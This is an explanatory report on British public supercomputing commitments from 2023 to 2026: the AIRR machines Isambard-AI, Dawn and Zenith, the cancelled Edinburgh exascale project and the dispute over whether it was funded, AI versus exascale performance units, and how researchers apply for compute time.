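# Britain's public compute commitments, from the 2023 AI Research Resource to the June 2026 AI Hardware Plan

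## The machines, the promises and the checks to apply

Since March 2023 British governments have promised public money for supercomputers, which join thousands of processors to work on a single problem. Some are for artificial intelligence (AI) and some are for scientific simulation. A Conservative government made the first promises. The Labour government that Keir Starmer led from 2024 to 2026 cancelled some of them and later made larger ones. Its last big commitment was the AI Hardware Plan of 8 June 2026, which set out £1.1 billion of public and private support for AI chips, computing and skills.

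Officials call the processing power such machines supply "compute". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran compute policy from 2023 until the government abolished the department in July 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, pays for part of the programme.

The promises are hard to compare because their funding amounts overlap, two separate machines have the same price, and officials and scientists measure computing power in two units that can differ by a factor of about a hundred.

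### What a public supercomputer is for

The older use of supercomputers is simulation, which lets researchers model things they cannot test in the real world, or cannot afford to. *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, gives blood flow in the heart, heatwaves, flood defences and volcanic eruptions as examples. The newer use is AI, both training (adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data) and inference (running the trained model).

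For years British researchers had too little public computing power. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap*, the July 2025 plan for public compute spending to 2030, described the existing public machines as routinely oversubscribed, so that researchers went elsewhere or settled for smaller projects. For AI, the government's remedy is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that UK researchers, small firms and public bodies can use free of charge. Its machines are Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn and Zenith at Cambridge. DSIT still expects private data centres to supply the vast majority of the country's compute.

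Many AI researchers already rent processors by the hour from cloud companies. But a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips have to be in one place on one very fast network. In *Isambard-AI*, the design paper for the Bristol machine, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) noted that dedicated, tightly connected capacity inside a single data centre can be hard to find on some public clouds. DSIT also wanted capacity on British soil that ministers could direct to national priorities and that could hold sensitive data, which it contrasted with capacity "rented from abroad".

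Neither argument is about price, and the Roadmap does not compare the cost of owning a machine with the cost of renting the same hours. DSIT planned to keep dedicated machines at the core for training, and to rent cloud capacity for peaks in demand, for inference and for work that does not need one tightly connected machine.

AI and simulation machines both now rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many sums in parallel, and EPCC (2026) expects the next Edinburgh simulation machine to be a large GPU system. The main difference is numerical precision, or how many digits the machine keeps for each number. A simulation of airflow over a wing calculates each moment from the one before, many thousands of times, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the result. Simulation programs therefore usually store each number in 64 bits, enough for about sixteen decimal digits.

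AI models can use much less precise arithmetic, because their output depends on billions of numbers and the last digits of any one of them matter little. Eight bits, which allow at most 256 values, are often enough. A chip can do far more 8-bit sums than 64-bit sums in a second, so designers of AI machines choose chips that are especially fast at low precision.

The two groups of users also work differently. Simulation users traditionally log in through a command line and queue their jobs. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI for people used to cloud services, with web-based tools and storage that can handle very large numbers of small reads.

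### Exascale and AI exaFLOPS

Computer scientists measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. One petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second, and one exaFLOPS is a billion billion. An exascale machine reaches one exaFLOPS at the high precision that simulation needs. The usual test is Linpack, which times a machine as it solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, was the first European machine to reach exascale. TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists its score as 1.000 exaFLOPS.

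AI exaFLOPS count operations at the lower precision that AI tolerates. British governments use this unit for the AIRR, which DSIT aims to expand from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. DSIT explained the unit by saying that a billion people with calculators would need 665 years to match one second of the AIRR's work. It did not give the precision of the calculations, which readers need to compare the figure with any other.

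The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* puts the machine at over 21 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and over 200 petaFLOPS in 64-bit. TOP500 lists its measured Linpack score as 216.5 petaFLOPS, or 0.2165 exaFLOPS, so the 8-bit figure is about 97 times the Linpack score. On Linpack, Isambard-AI is about a fifth as fast as JUPITER, Europe's first exascale system, which scored 1.000 exaFLOPS. Comparing Isambard-AI's 8-bit figure with JUPITER's Linpack score would wrongly suggest that Isambard-AI is twenty-one times as fast.

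The 21 exaFLOPS figure is also a specification, not a test result. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues published it in 2024, before the full machine existed, and it is close to the product of 5,448 chips and the roughly 4 petaFLOPS they gave per chip at 8-bit precision. Programs seldom reach such peaks. Even on Linpack, Isambard-AI reached 216.5 petaFLOPS out of a theoretical 278.6. There is also no fixed rate for converting one unit into the other, because the ratio depends on the chip.

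### Two machines at £750 million each

The government plans one large machine of each kind and has put the same price on both. The simulation machine is the Next National Supercomputing Service (NNSS) at Edinburgh, which will succeed the national machine there, ARCHER2. The Treasury committed up to £750 million to it in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years.

DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced the AI machine a year later. The £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR is heterogeneous, meaning it combines several kinds of chip, each suited to different work. It had no host in June 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice last updated on 29 July, still invited organisations to say whether they could offer a site.

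Both sums appear in the UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The £1.1 billion includes the AI machine but not the Edinburgh machine, which is additional. At least one newspaper treated the two machines as one on the day of the announcement. The summary of AiF's *Великобритания создаст национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ за 750 млн фунтов* (2026), a Russian report on the AI machine, gave the correct price and date, 2030, but placed the machine at the University of Edinburgh. This error removes £750 million from the planned total and gives the AI machine a site it did not have.

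DSIT wants the first phase of the AI machine to go live in early 2028, and EPCC expects its own service to start in the first quarter of that year, so dates are little help in telling which machine a report describes. A report that mentions ARCHER2 or modelling and simulation is probably about the Edinburgh machine, while one that mentions the AIRR, mixed chips or inference is probably about the AI machine.

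### The main commitments, March 2023 to December 2026

The rows below overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The Compute Roadmap's £2 billion, for example, includes both the AIRR expansion and the Edinburgh machine. The price of Isambard-AI comes from a November 2023 report by insideHPC, a trade news site. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, traces the twentyfold expansion to January 2025. The newest rows come from two press releases, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

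| Date | Machine or programme | Sum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Fund for an exascale machine and the AIRR | £900m | The AIRR opened; Labour cancelled the exascale machine in August 2024 |
| October 2023 | Exascale machine at Edinburgh | £800m | Labour cancelled it in August 2024; the NNSS took its place in 2025 |
| November 2023 | Isambard-AI at Bristol | £225m | The full machine has served users since August 2025 |
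| November 2023 | Further compute for AI | £500m | Labour cancelled it in August 2024 |
| January 2025 | Twentyfold expansion of the AIRR by 2030 | Over £1bn | Zenith has added capacity; the 2030 target remains open |
| June 2025 | NNSS, the Edinburgh simulation machine | Up to £750m | EPCC expects a winning supplier in early 2027 |
| July 2025 | Compute Roadmap, covering the two rows above | Up to £2bn | Spending runs to 2030 |
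| June 2026 | AI Hardware Plan, public and private money | £1.1bn | The Cabinet Office counts over £300m as delivered |
| June 2026 | Heterogeneous AI supercomputer, within the plan | £750m | The Cabinet Office describes the commitment as "advancing" |
| December 2026 | Chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, within the £750m | £146.8m | The government has announced the contracts |
| December 2026 | AIRR Foundry at Durham, a machine for demonstrating British hardware | £9.8m | The government has announced the money |

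Of the machines in the table that cost more than £200 million, only Isambard-AI was open to users by December 2026.

### From announcement to open access

A promise becomes a working machine in seven steps, and a project can stop at any of them.

1. Announcement: a minister names a sum and a machine. This alone binds nobody.
2. Budget: the Treasury allots money to the department, usually in a Spending Review.
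3. Business case: the department sets out the costs, the benefits and the alternatives. For a project of this size it also needs the Treasury's approval.
4. Site and power: somebody has to find a building, cooling and a grid connection. Power can fix the size of the machine. Bristol first proposed 3,000 GPUs, DSIT asked for as many as the site's 5 megawatts could run, and the suppliers fitted 5,448. The new AI machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts.
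5. Procurement: suppliers bid and the buyer signs a contract.
6. Installation: the supplier delivers and connects the machine, and the buyer tests it before accepting it.
7. Open access: researchers from outside the project apply for time and run their work.

According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, a traditional machine of Isambard-AI's scale takes three to five years from funding to deployment. Bristol took less than two, partly because it put the computer in a prefabricated data centre instead of a new building.

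The order of these steps can vary. At Edinburgh, builders finished the frame of the building that will house the machine in September 2026, months before anyone expected to know who would supply the computer. For the AI machine, DSIT planned to buy the first chips in the summer of 2026, while it was still collecting offers from possible hosts. That project was still at an early stage in July, seven weeks after ministers had announced the £750 million, when DSIT warned possible hosts in the same notice that any award depended on "governance, approvals, budget availability and policy priorities".

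### The five checks

A Spending Review allocation or a signed contract is good evidence that the money exists, while a speech is weak evidence. A promise of "up to £750 million" sets a maximum but no minimum. The ministers who cancelled the Edinburgh exascale machine in 2024 said their predecessors had never budgeted for it.

One check is whether the money is new, because governments can announce a sum twice, enlarge an old one or count private investment in the total. The June 2026 plan included £150 million for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. DSIT had previously announced £100 million for the same purpose, so the new money was £50 million.

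One check is what the money buys. A supercomputer's quoted price may or may not include the building, electricity and staff. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of Isambard-AI at over £200 million for the hardware and its data centre, and at over £300 million including five to six years of running costs. The £750 million for the new AI machine has to cover a data centre as well as chips, and DSIT said only that it "may" find additional money for operations. The unit of performance also needs checking, because a figure in AI exaFLOPS describes a much smaller machine than the same figure in exascale terms.

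A machine's start date depends on what "live" means, which can be the first cabinet, the full machine or the first outside user. Early users got access to Isambard-AI in late 2024, but only to a first phase of 168 chips, about 3 per cent of the total. The full system took its first real users in August 2025. Expected dates also change. In July 2025 DSIT expected the Edinburgh machine in early 2027, a year before the date that EPCC now gives.

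Access to the AIRR is free, but users have to apply for time. DSIT guaranteed separate shares to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models for dangers, and to Sovereign AI, the government unit and £500 million fund that backs British AI companies. A university group can apply only for what remains, so the AIRR's total capacity overstates what is available to it.

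## Whether the money existed: the 2023 pledges and the 2024 cancellation

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for an £800 million exascale supercomputer. Labour cancelled it ten months later. Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state at DSIT, said he had not cut anything, because nobody had ever set money aside for the supercomputer. The Conservatives say it was fully funded. The public record mostly supports Kyle about the money, but not his further claim that the project never existed. It also suggests that Labour could have paid for the supercomputer by giving up something else.

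### The review behind the promises

Officials had been considering an exascale machine for years before a chancellor promised one. In *National Supercomputing*, EPCC's director, Mark Parsons (2025), dated the first draft of a business case to August 2019. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that UKRI and the business department of the day commissioned a case for such a machine but did not approve it. ARCHER2, the national machine that Britain did open, ranked 22nd in the world in November 2021 and had about a fiftieth of exascale speed.

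In June 2022 the government announced an independent review of the computing the country would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired the panel. In the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, the panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine in the top 25. It blamed piecemeal buying and the lack of a long-term plan.

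The panel made ten recommendations and asked the government to carry them out as a package. It proposed buying the exascale machine in phases, starting in 2023 and reaching full exascale in 2026, so that users had time to prepare and the government got better value. AI researchers needed help sooner, so the panel wanted the AIRR set up by summer 2023. It also asked for a published roadmap by spring 2024 and a national body to coordinate public computing.

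Nine days later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, took up the two recommendations that involved buying large machines. The National Audit Office found that the government did not act on the calls for a long-term plan until July 2025, though those calls dated back to an earlier review in 2021.

### From £900 million to £1.6 billion

In his Budget speech on 15 March 2023, Hunt said "I today commit around £900 million of funding", according to Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*, a trade press report that described the money as "allocated". In the Budget document, however, the government said it would invest "in the region of £900 million", "subject to the usual business case processes", according to the passage quoted in EPCC's *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*. The sum had to cover both the exascale machine and the AIRR, and the passage did not divide it between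 them.

Peter Coveney, who runs a computational science centre at University College London, and Roger Highfield, science director of the Science Museum, doubted that the £900 million would be enough. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* (2023), they estimated that an exascale machine would cost at least half a billion pounds, and that software, skills and other support would cost as much again. On their estimate, the machine and its support would have cost at least £1 billion, more than the entire £900 million.

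The promises then grew three times in the autumn:

- In October 2023 UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* named Edinburgh as the likely site for the first phase of the exascale machine. UKRI still gave the joint total of about £900 million, but the machine now had its own price of £800 million, a figure that Kyle later used in evidence to Parliament.
- Ministers raised the AIRR's share to £300 million. By the following summer the AIRR had received that money, according to UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects*.
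- On 22 November, in the Autumn Statement, Hunt promised another £500 million for AI computing, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) described as new investment. He planned to spend it over two years, according to The Independent's *Chancellor pledges £500m investment to boost UK AI development*.

The first two items total £1.1 billion, £200 million more than Hunt had announced in March. The £500 million brought the total to £1.6 billion, consistent with the government's description at the time of "over £1.5 billion". The promises had grown by more than three-quarters in eight months, but DSIT had still not received approval to buy the largest machine.

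### What Labour cancelled and what it kept

Within a month of Labour's victory in the July 2024 general election, BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that DSIT had dropped the £800 million machine and the further £500 million for the AIRR. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had just told the Commons that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion gap in the public finances. The data-centre news site DCD reported that she had asked departments to find £3.1 billion in savings.

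The AIRR kept its earlier £300 million, which paid for its first machines, at Bristol and Cambridge. Sofia Villegas (2024) reported in *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut* that DSIT had already distributed the money and that the spending would continue as planned.

The cancellation left the University of Edinburgh with an empty new wing, which it had spent £31 million on to house the exascale machine. John Womersley, an adviser to the university and former head of one of the national research councils, told Times Higher Education that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down" but had thought it would probably go ahead. The building is good evidence that the university trusted the promise, but it does not show that the Treasury had paid for the computer.

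### The dispute over "unfunded"

Kyle gave his fullest account on 5 November 2024, in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). He said nobody had been able to show him a single piece of paper with DSIT's name at the top that confirmed the funding. He said his choices were to cut other parts of his budget, to go on talking about the projects without admitting that the money did not exist, or to look for new money, which was not there. He denied making a cut, "because the programme did not exist in the first place".

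The argument continued six months later. Alan Mak, the Conservative science spokesman, twice told the Commons that the project had been "fully funded", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). Kyle replied that the Treasury had not sent his department "a single letter" about it, and Mak did not cite a document in response.

Andrew Griffith, who held Mak's post in August 2024, had made a better argument. He said the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion for 2024-25, and that the increase benefited both AI and exascale computing. He also said that, when the election was called, officials had told ministers DSIT would probably underspend its budget for the year.

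The strongest form of the Conservative case is that nothing stopped Labour from going ahead, because departments do not need a separate Treasury grant for every project. DSIT had a large and growing research budget, with some room in it that year, and ministers had publicly chosen to spend part of it on this machine. On this view, the next Spending Review would have covered the later years, as it does for any project that outlasts the current one. The Conservative manifesto also promised to raise research spending by a further 10 per cent.

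The history of the AIRR supports this argument to some extent, because it shows that a conditional announcement could lead to real spending. The AIRR began under the same £900 million promise, with the same condition about business cases, and its money reached Bristol and Cambridge.

### Testing both claims

The UK government (2023) published a table with the March 2023 Budget showing its policy decisions and what each would cost in each year. The table has no line for the £900 million, although it has one for an AI research prize costing about £5 million a year. The table records changes to the total that departments may spend, so a project that DSIT paid for out of its existing budget would not appear in it. The missing line shows only that Hunt did not add £900 million to departments' budgets when he made the promise. The money had to come out of existing plans or from a later decision.

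The dates are a bigger problem for the Conservatives. The Spending Review then in force ended in March 2025. For the three years after that, the Budget included an assumed total for departmental spending but no settlements for individual departments. Engineers were due to start installing the first phase at Edinburgh in 2025, so most of the £800 million would probably have fallen in years for which DSIT did not yet have a budget. Griffith's record £20 billion and the underspend that officials had forecast were both for 2024-25, so neither could have covered a supplier's bills in 2026.

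An underspend is also weak evidence of spare money, because a fund can have money left over while the organisation that runs it is short. The National Audit Office found that UKRI's fund for large research projects underspent by £81 million, or 18 per cent. UKRI knew that some projects were running late, but from November 2023 it did not let others bring their spending forward, because it had to keep within its overall budget. Hunt promised the extra £500 million that same November.

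The investment also needed an approved business case, whichever budget the money came from. On the day of the 2023 Budget an MP asked which department's budget would supply the £900 million, and when. A week later the DSIT minister George Freeman (2023) replied in *ICT* without naming a budget or a timetable. He said the investment was "subject to business case approval" and that details would follow once the process ended. According to Parsons's timeline, UKRI's formal approvals process began in March 2023. The timeline shows business-case revisions and preparations for buying the machine in the seventeen months before the cancellation, but no approval.

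Departments do not usually publish their letters from the Treasury, so outsiders cannot fully check Kyle's statement that none existed. But former ministers would have known of such a letter, and the Conservatives have had good reason to cite it. No public document supports Mak's "fully funded" claim, which also does not fit with Freeman's answer. Kyle is very likely right that DSIT had no money assigned to the exascale machine.

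Kyle's claim that the programme did not exist is much weaker. By 2024 the project had a preferred site, a new building and a design with 24,000 GPUs, and UKRI had been working on its approvals for more than a year. The National Audit Office described it as a proposal that the government cancelled because of "short-term affordability challenges". Cancelling it for that reason was a judgement about priorities, and the first option on Kyle's own list of choices was to cut something else.

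DSIT could have funded the exascale machine by cutting other research spending, though the cut would not have been small. The department spent £12.6 billion on research and development in 2024-25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The machine's £800 million, spread evenly over five years, is £160 million a year, or about 1.3 per cent of that. This average understates the difficulty, because hardware has to be paid for early and a department cannot easily withdraw grants it has already agreed. Still, Reeves's first Budget, in October 2024, raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms without restoring the machine. Kyle had inherited an unfunded promise, and he and the Treasury then decided that other things mattered more.

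### The complaint about stop-go funding

Many researchers were more concerned that this had happened before than about which party was right about the money. A week after the cancellation, Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called British policy a "stop-go shambles". They agreed with Labour that the plans were underfunded, which they said they had suspected, but they objected to how both parties made decisions. The United States, China, Japan and others had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale machines, while British plans depended on whichever minister was in office.

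In March 2023 Coveney and Highfield had given an example of a supercomputing effort that lost momentum. In 2010 the research council in charge of supercomputing announced that Britain would have no national machine after 2012. Coveney led the protests, and the science minister, David Willetts, released about £600 million for supercomputing. Momentum faded when Willetts left the job, and Britain bought ARCHER and then ARCHER2, neither of which has GPUs. Coveney and Highfield saw the same risk in Hunt's promise, and took the clause about business cases as a sign of it. They wanted a plan lasting decades that covered hardware, software and trained staff, and that served both AI and simulation.

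Coveney has a stake in the decision, since he uses very large machines to simulate blood flow. Womersley, who also regretted the cancellation, warned against putting too much money into the fastest machine. He said that for every problem that needs an exascale computer, ten need a machine with a tenth of the power. A country could follow a steady long-term plan and still decide not to buy one of the most powerful machines.

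But delays are unusually damaging in this field. The National Audit Office noted that supercomputers often need replacing after about five years and are most useful when new. ARCHER2 opened eighteen months late, and would have ranked 13th in the world if it had opened on time. By the time of the audit, it had fallen from 22nd to 88th.

One advantage of waiting is that chips improve. The 2024 Edinburgh design needed 24,000 GPUs, while Parsons expected that 8,000 to 12,000 of the chips available by early 2027 would reach exascale. This partly supports Kyle's argument that he should plan for current needs instead of reviving promises from several years earlier. But Parsons thought Britain should now aim for at least twice exascale speed, because a machine that reached exascale with so many fewer chips would have less memory and could not run such large calculations.

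In reply to critics, Kyle promised the Lords committee that the government's own plans would be "fully costed, fully funded", with the Treasury's agreement. DSIT also pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write. Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, who had sat on Ghahramani's panel, said new proposals had to come quickly. Kyle (2025) laid the Compute Roadmap before Parliament on 21 July 2025, almost a year after the cancellation and a month after the Treasury had restored funding for the Edinburgh supercomputer.

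A roadmap addresses the complaint that Britain had no plan, but it does less to prevent stopping and starting, because a later government can drop a plan unless the budget lasts as long as the plan does. Labour had promised ten-year research budgets "where appropriate". By March 2026, the National Audit Office counted two DSIT programmes with budgets running beyond the current Spending Review. One was the National Quantum Computing Centre, which has at least £287 million over ten years. Most other programmes still depend on the next Spending Review for further funding.

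### Where to look for the money

Anyone checking whether a new promise is funded can start with the policy table in the Budget or Autumn Statement, where a line shows that the Treasury has added money and in which years. If there is no line, they can check whether the department's Spending Review settlement covers the years when payments are due. If the settlement ends before the supplier delivers the machine, the largest payments depend on a later decision, perhaps by a different government.

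Parliament also votes on each department's spending every year through the Estimates, and approves changes late in the year through Supplementary Estimates. The House of Commons Scrutiny Unit's *Supplementary Estimates 2022-23 and Spring Budget 2023* (2023) explains how they fit into the budget calendar. Estimates are authoritative but slow to reflect changes. In December 2024 Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, was already responsible for the spending of several teams that had joined the department that summer, but she told MPs that their budgets would be formally transferred only with the Supplementary Estimates (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Estimates also group spending under broad headings, so they may not show the spending on an individual machine.

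Short of a signed contract, the best evidence that a single project has funding is an approved business case that gives a sum and a period. The exascale machine never had one, unlike the quantum centre, whose ten-year budget the Treasury approved in July 2025.

The wording of a promise is often enough to raise doubts before any of these documents appear. In March 2023 the sum was approximate, was not split between the two projects it covered, and was conditional on a process that had only just begun. When an MP asked whose budget it would come from, the minister did not say. In June 2026, by contrast, Emran Mian, Munby's successor as permanent secretary, told the Public Accounts Committee that the AIRR expansion was an investment of over £1 billion that "we are funded to deliver in this spending review period". He named the period and said the money was there, and he had to answer to Parliament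 for his department's spending. Freeman could not have said the same about the exascale machine in 2023, though Mian's statement is still weaker evidence than a contract.

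## Whether machines were built and used: Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge, both funded by the AIRR, were in service in late 2026. Zenith had replaced Dawn, an earlier Cambridge machine. Time on the machines is scarce. In three months of 2026, start-ups alone requested more processor time than Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

### Isambard-AI: two years from first call to full service

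In early July 2023 the government asked the country's supercomputer operators whether any of them could supply space, power and staff for a large AI machine within twelve months. The University of Bristol could. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who built the machine, Bristol submitted a proposal in mid-July and had its first call with DSIT on 18 August. The government announced the award on 13 September. By mid-October the university had run a competition and given the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker.

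The chips are Nvidia GH200s, which each combine a GPU with a general-purpose processor. The first 168 went into a prefabricated data centre that arrived on trucks on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled it in 24 hours, and by 26 March the machine was repeating its factory tests. The second phase added 5,280 chips, in twelve cabinets of 440, in a separate prefabricated centre next to the first.

Isambard-AI's builders had expected early users in May or June 2024 and the full system by the end of that year, which was a very ambitious target. They missed both dates. Engineers did not install the second phase until early 2025, according to the University of Bristol, and the full machine opened to users that August, about eight months late.

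Kyle switched on Isambard-AI at a ceremony on 17 July 2025. He said the AIRR was "now fully up and running", according to the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025). More than 80 teams had already applied. Only a few weeks separated the ceremony from the first real users, so in this case the official date was a fair guide to when the machine came into use.

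Bristol's biggest advantage was that the university was already building a smaller machine, Isambard 3, in a car park on a science park at the edge of the city. The site had spare power, and planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also had recent experience with prefabricated data centres, which a factory can build while contractors lay the concrete. They bought a type of chip that already had mature software.

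Few of these advantages will apply to the AIRR supercomputer planned for 2030, which needs four to six times as much power and will include chips new to the market. How quickly Bristol built Isambard-AI is therefore weak evidence of when that machine will be ready.

The site also limited what Bristol could build. The data centre had to fit into about 550 square metres, so the chips are densely packed and cooled by liquid. The University of Bristol says cooling adds about 6 per cent to the computer's energy use. Bristol designed the machine to use all the site's power, so it cannot grow much. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reported that its creators now want money for a bigger one in the field opposite. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and had slipped to 15th by the time she wrote.

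### Dawn and Zenith at Cambridge

Dawn was smaller than Isambard-AI and came sooner. Dell made its 256 servers, and Intel made the four GPUs in each, 1,024 in total. Dawn was delivered eight weeks after the purchase order, according to a March 2025 presentation published by ARCHER2 (2025), the national simulation service. The University of Cambridge's user guide, *Dawn*, dates early access to January 2024, before any outside researcher could use Isambard-AI.

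When Isambard-AI launched in Bristol, the university put the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn at 23 AI exaFLOPS. Isambard-AI provides just over 21 of these and Dawn roughly two. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guidance, puts total investment in both machines at over £350 million by 2030. If that total covers the same running costs as the builders' figure of £300 million or more for Isambard-AI, Dawn's share is very roughly £50 million.

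The University of Cambridge announced £36 million for Zenith, an upgrade to raise its AIRR capacity sixfold by spring 2026. DSIT paid £16 million of this and UKRI £20 million, according to *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* in the student newspaper Varsity. Dell again supplied the servers, this time with AMD GPUs. If "sixfold" refers to AI exaFLOPS, Zenith has about 12, a little over half of Isambard-AI's total. Cambridge calls Zenith the country's largest "AI-for-science platform", apparently not counting Isambard-AI in that category.

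Zenith's launch ceremony was held in June 2026, in the same week as the AI Hardware Plan. The University of Cambridge reported that more than 80 guests attended, including the DSIT minister James Frith and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Researchers had to wait about two more months to use the new servers, which entered early access in August, according to the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

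| Machine | Suppliers | Chips | Cost | First users | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | HPE, Nvidia | 5,448 | £225m | Late 2024 (168 chips); August 2025 (all) | In full service |
| Dawn | Dell, Intel | 1,024 | Roughly £50m, by subtraction | January 2024 | Off the government's list |
| Zenith | Dell, AMD | Eight in each server; about six times Dawn's power | £36m | August 2026 | In service |

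Dawn's exit was less publicised than Zenith's arrival. Cambridge University Hospitals, a local health trust, announced in June that Zenith "replaces" Dawn. In August the government's web page *AI Research Resource* (2025) still listed Isambard-AI and Dawn as the AIRR's two machines, but by November it listed Zenith instead of Dawn. A total of British capacity at the end of 2026 should therefore include Zenith but not Dawn, which makes the gain at Cambridge about five times Dawn's power, not six.

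Dawn has also been out of service at times. It shared a data hall with many other university systems, and the university has been rebuilding the hall's power and cooling since 2025. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption June 2025* records a cooling failure on 7 August 2025 that took two weeks to resolve, and a planned stoppage of Dawn in April 2026. *Too hot to compute* (2026), a blog post by the weather company OpenWeather, reports that Dawn then went offline on 27 June 2026, during a record heatwave, and did not fully return until 6 July. The university had also provisionally scheduled a shutdown of up to eight days for December 2026, which could affect Zenith if it runs from the same hall.

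### Who may apply, and for how much

Researchers at universities, public bodies and charities can apply, and so can companies. The work has to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Applicants ask for GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

In the Compute Roadmap, DSIT divided the AIRR's capacity into three tracks. General use covers short projects from a wide range of users, who apply through a simple process. Mission-driven science covers longer projects in fields that ministers have chosen, selected through calls with deadlines. The third track is reserved for the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI, which allocate their own hours. DSIT set no percentages for the tracks.

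The general track has mostly offered small allocations. Its two permanent routes are Gateway, for people new to AI supercomputers or testing their code, and Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized firms. A third route, Innovator, offered more but closed in January 2026. The first science call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), opened in November 2025 with much larger allocations, and the *AI open access call* (2026) followed in summer 2026. The last column below converts each upper limit into time on the whole of Isambard-AI.

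| Route | For whom | GPU hours per project | Upper limit as time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | Under 2 hours |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | Under 4 hours |
| Innovator (closed) | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 28 hours |
| AI for Science (closed) | Teams in priority fields | 200,000 to 1 million | Nearly 8 days |
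| AI open access (closed) | Teams in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Nearly 11 days |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups it selects | Up to 1 million | Nearly 8 days |

Computing time on the AIRR is free, but it comes with no money for staff or data, and subsidy law limits how much of a company's project it can cover. Under the rules of the open access call, free computing could cover at most 45 per cent of the eligible costs of a small firm developing a product. If the firm won hours worth £90,000, the project would have to cost at least £200,000, and the firm would have to find the other £110,000. This limit does not apply to academic groups.

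The open access call offered up to 8 million GPU hours on the machine, enough for five projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum. Applicants reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who failed to submit their reviews automatically lost their own application. UKRI then sorted proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, but if the hours ran short, UKRI could draw lots within the top and middle tiers, so a strong proposal could lose by chance.

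### How the purpose changed after 2023

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described the original aim as providing a national AI machine for open research, which had none. Because the government announced Isambard-AI shortly before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, it also made research on AI safety and trustworthiness a priority for the AIRR.

The 2025 tracks still serve both aims, but more narrowly. Open research has to compete with ministers' priorities. DSIT criticised the old way of allocating public machines for putting too much weight on keeping them busy and too little on results, and summed up its new approach as "inclusivity, but not equality". Safety research has a guaranteed share, but it belongs to one government body. The six priority fields in the 2026 open access call were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and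 quantum technology. A university group working on AI safety would have had to present its work as part of one of these fields, find a partner with reserved hours, or make do with Gateway.

Support for start-ups has grown the most. Small firms were always among the intended users, but the 2023 plans included nothing like Sovereign AI, which offers both computing time and investment and can choose companies for strategic reasons. In April 2026 it gave its first six start-ups access to the AIRR, according to the press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. They included Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Cosine, which builds coding models for defence and other regulated industries. In return, the government took a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the six.

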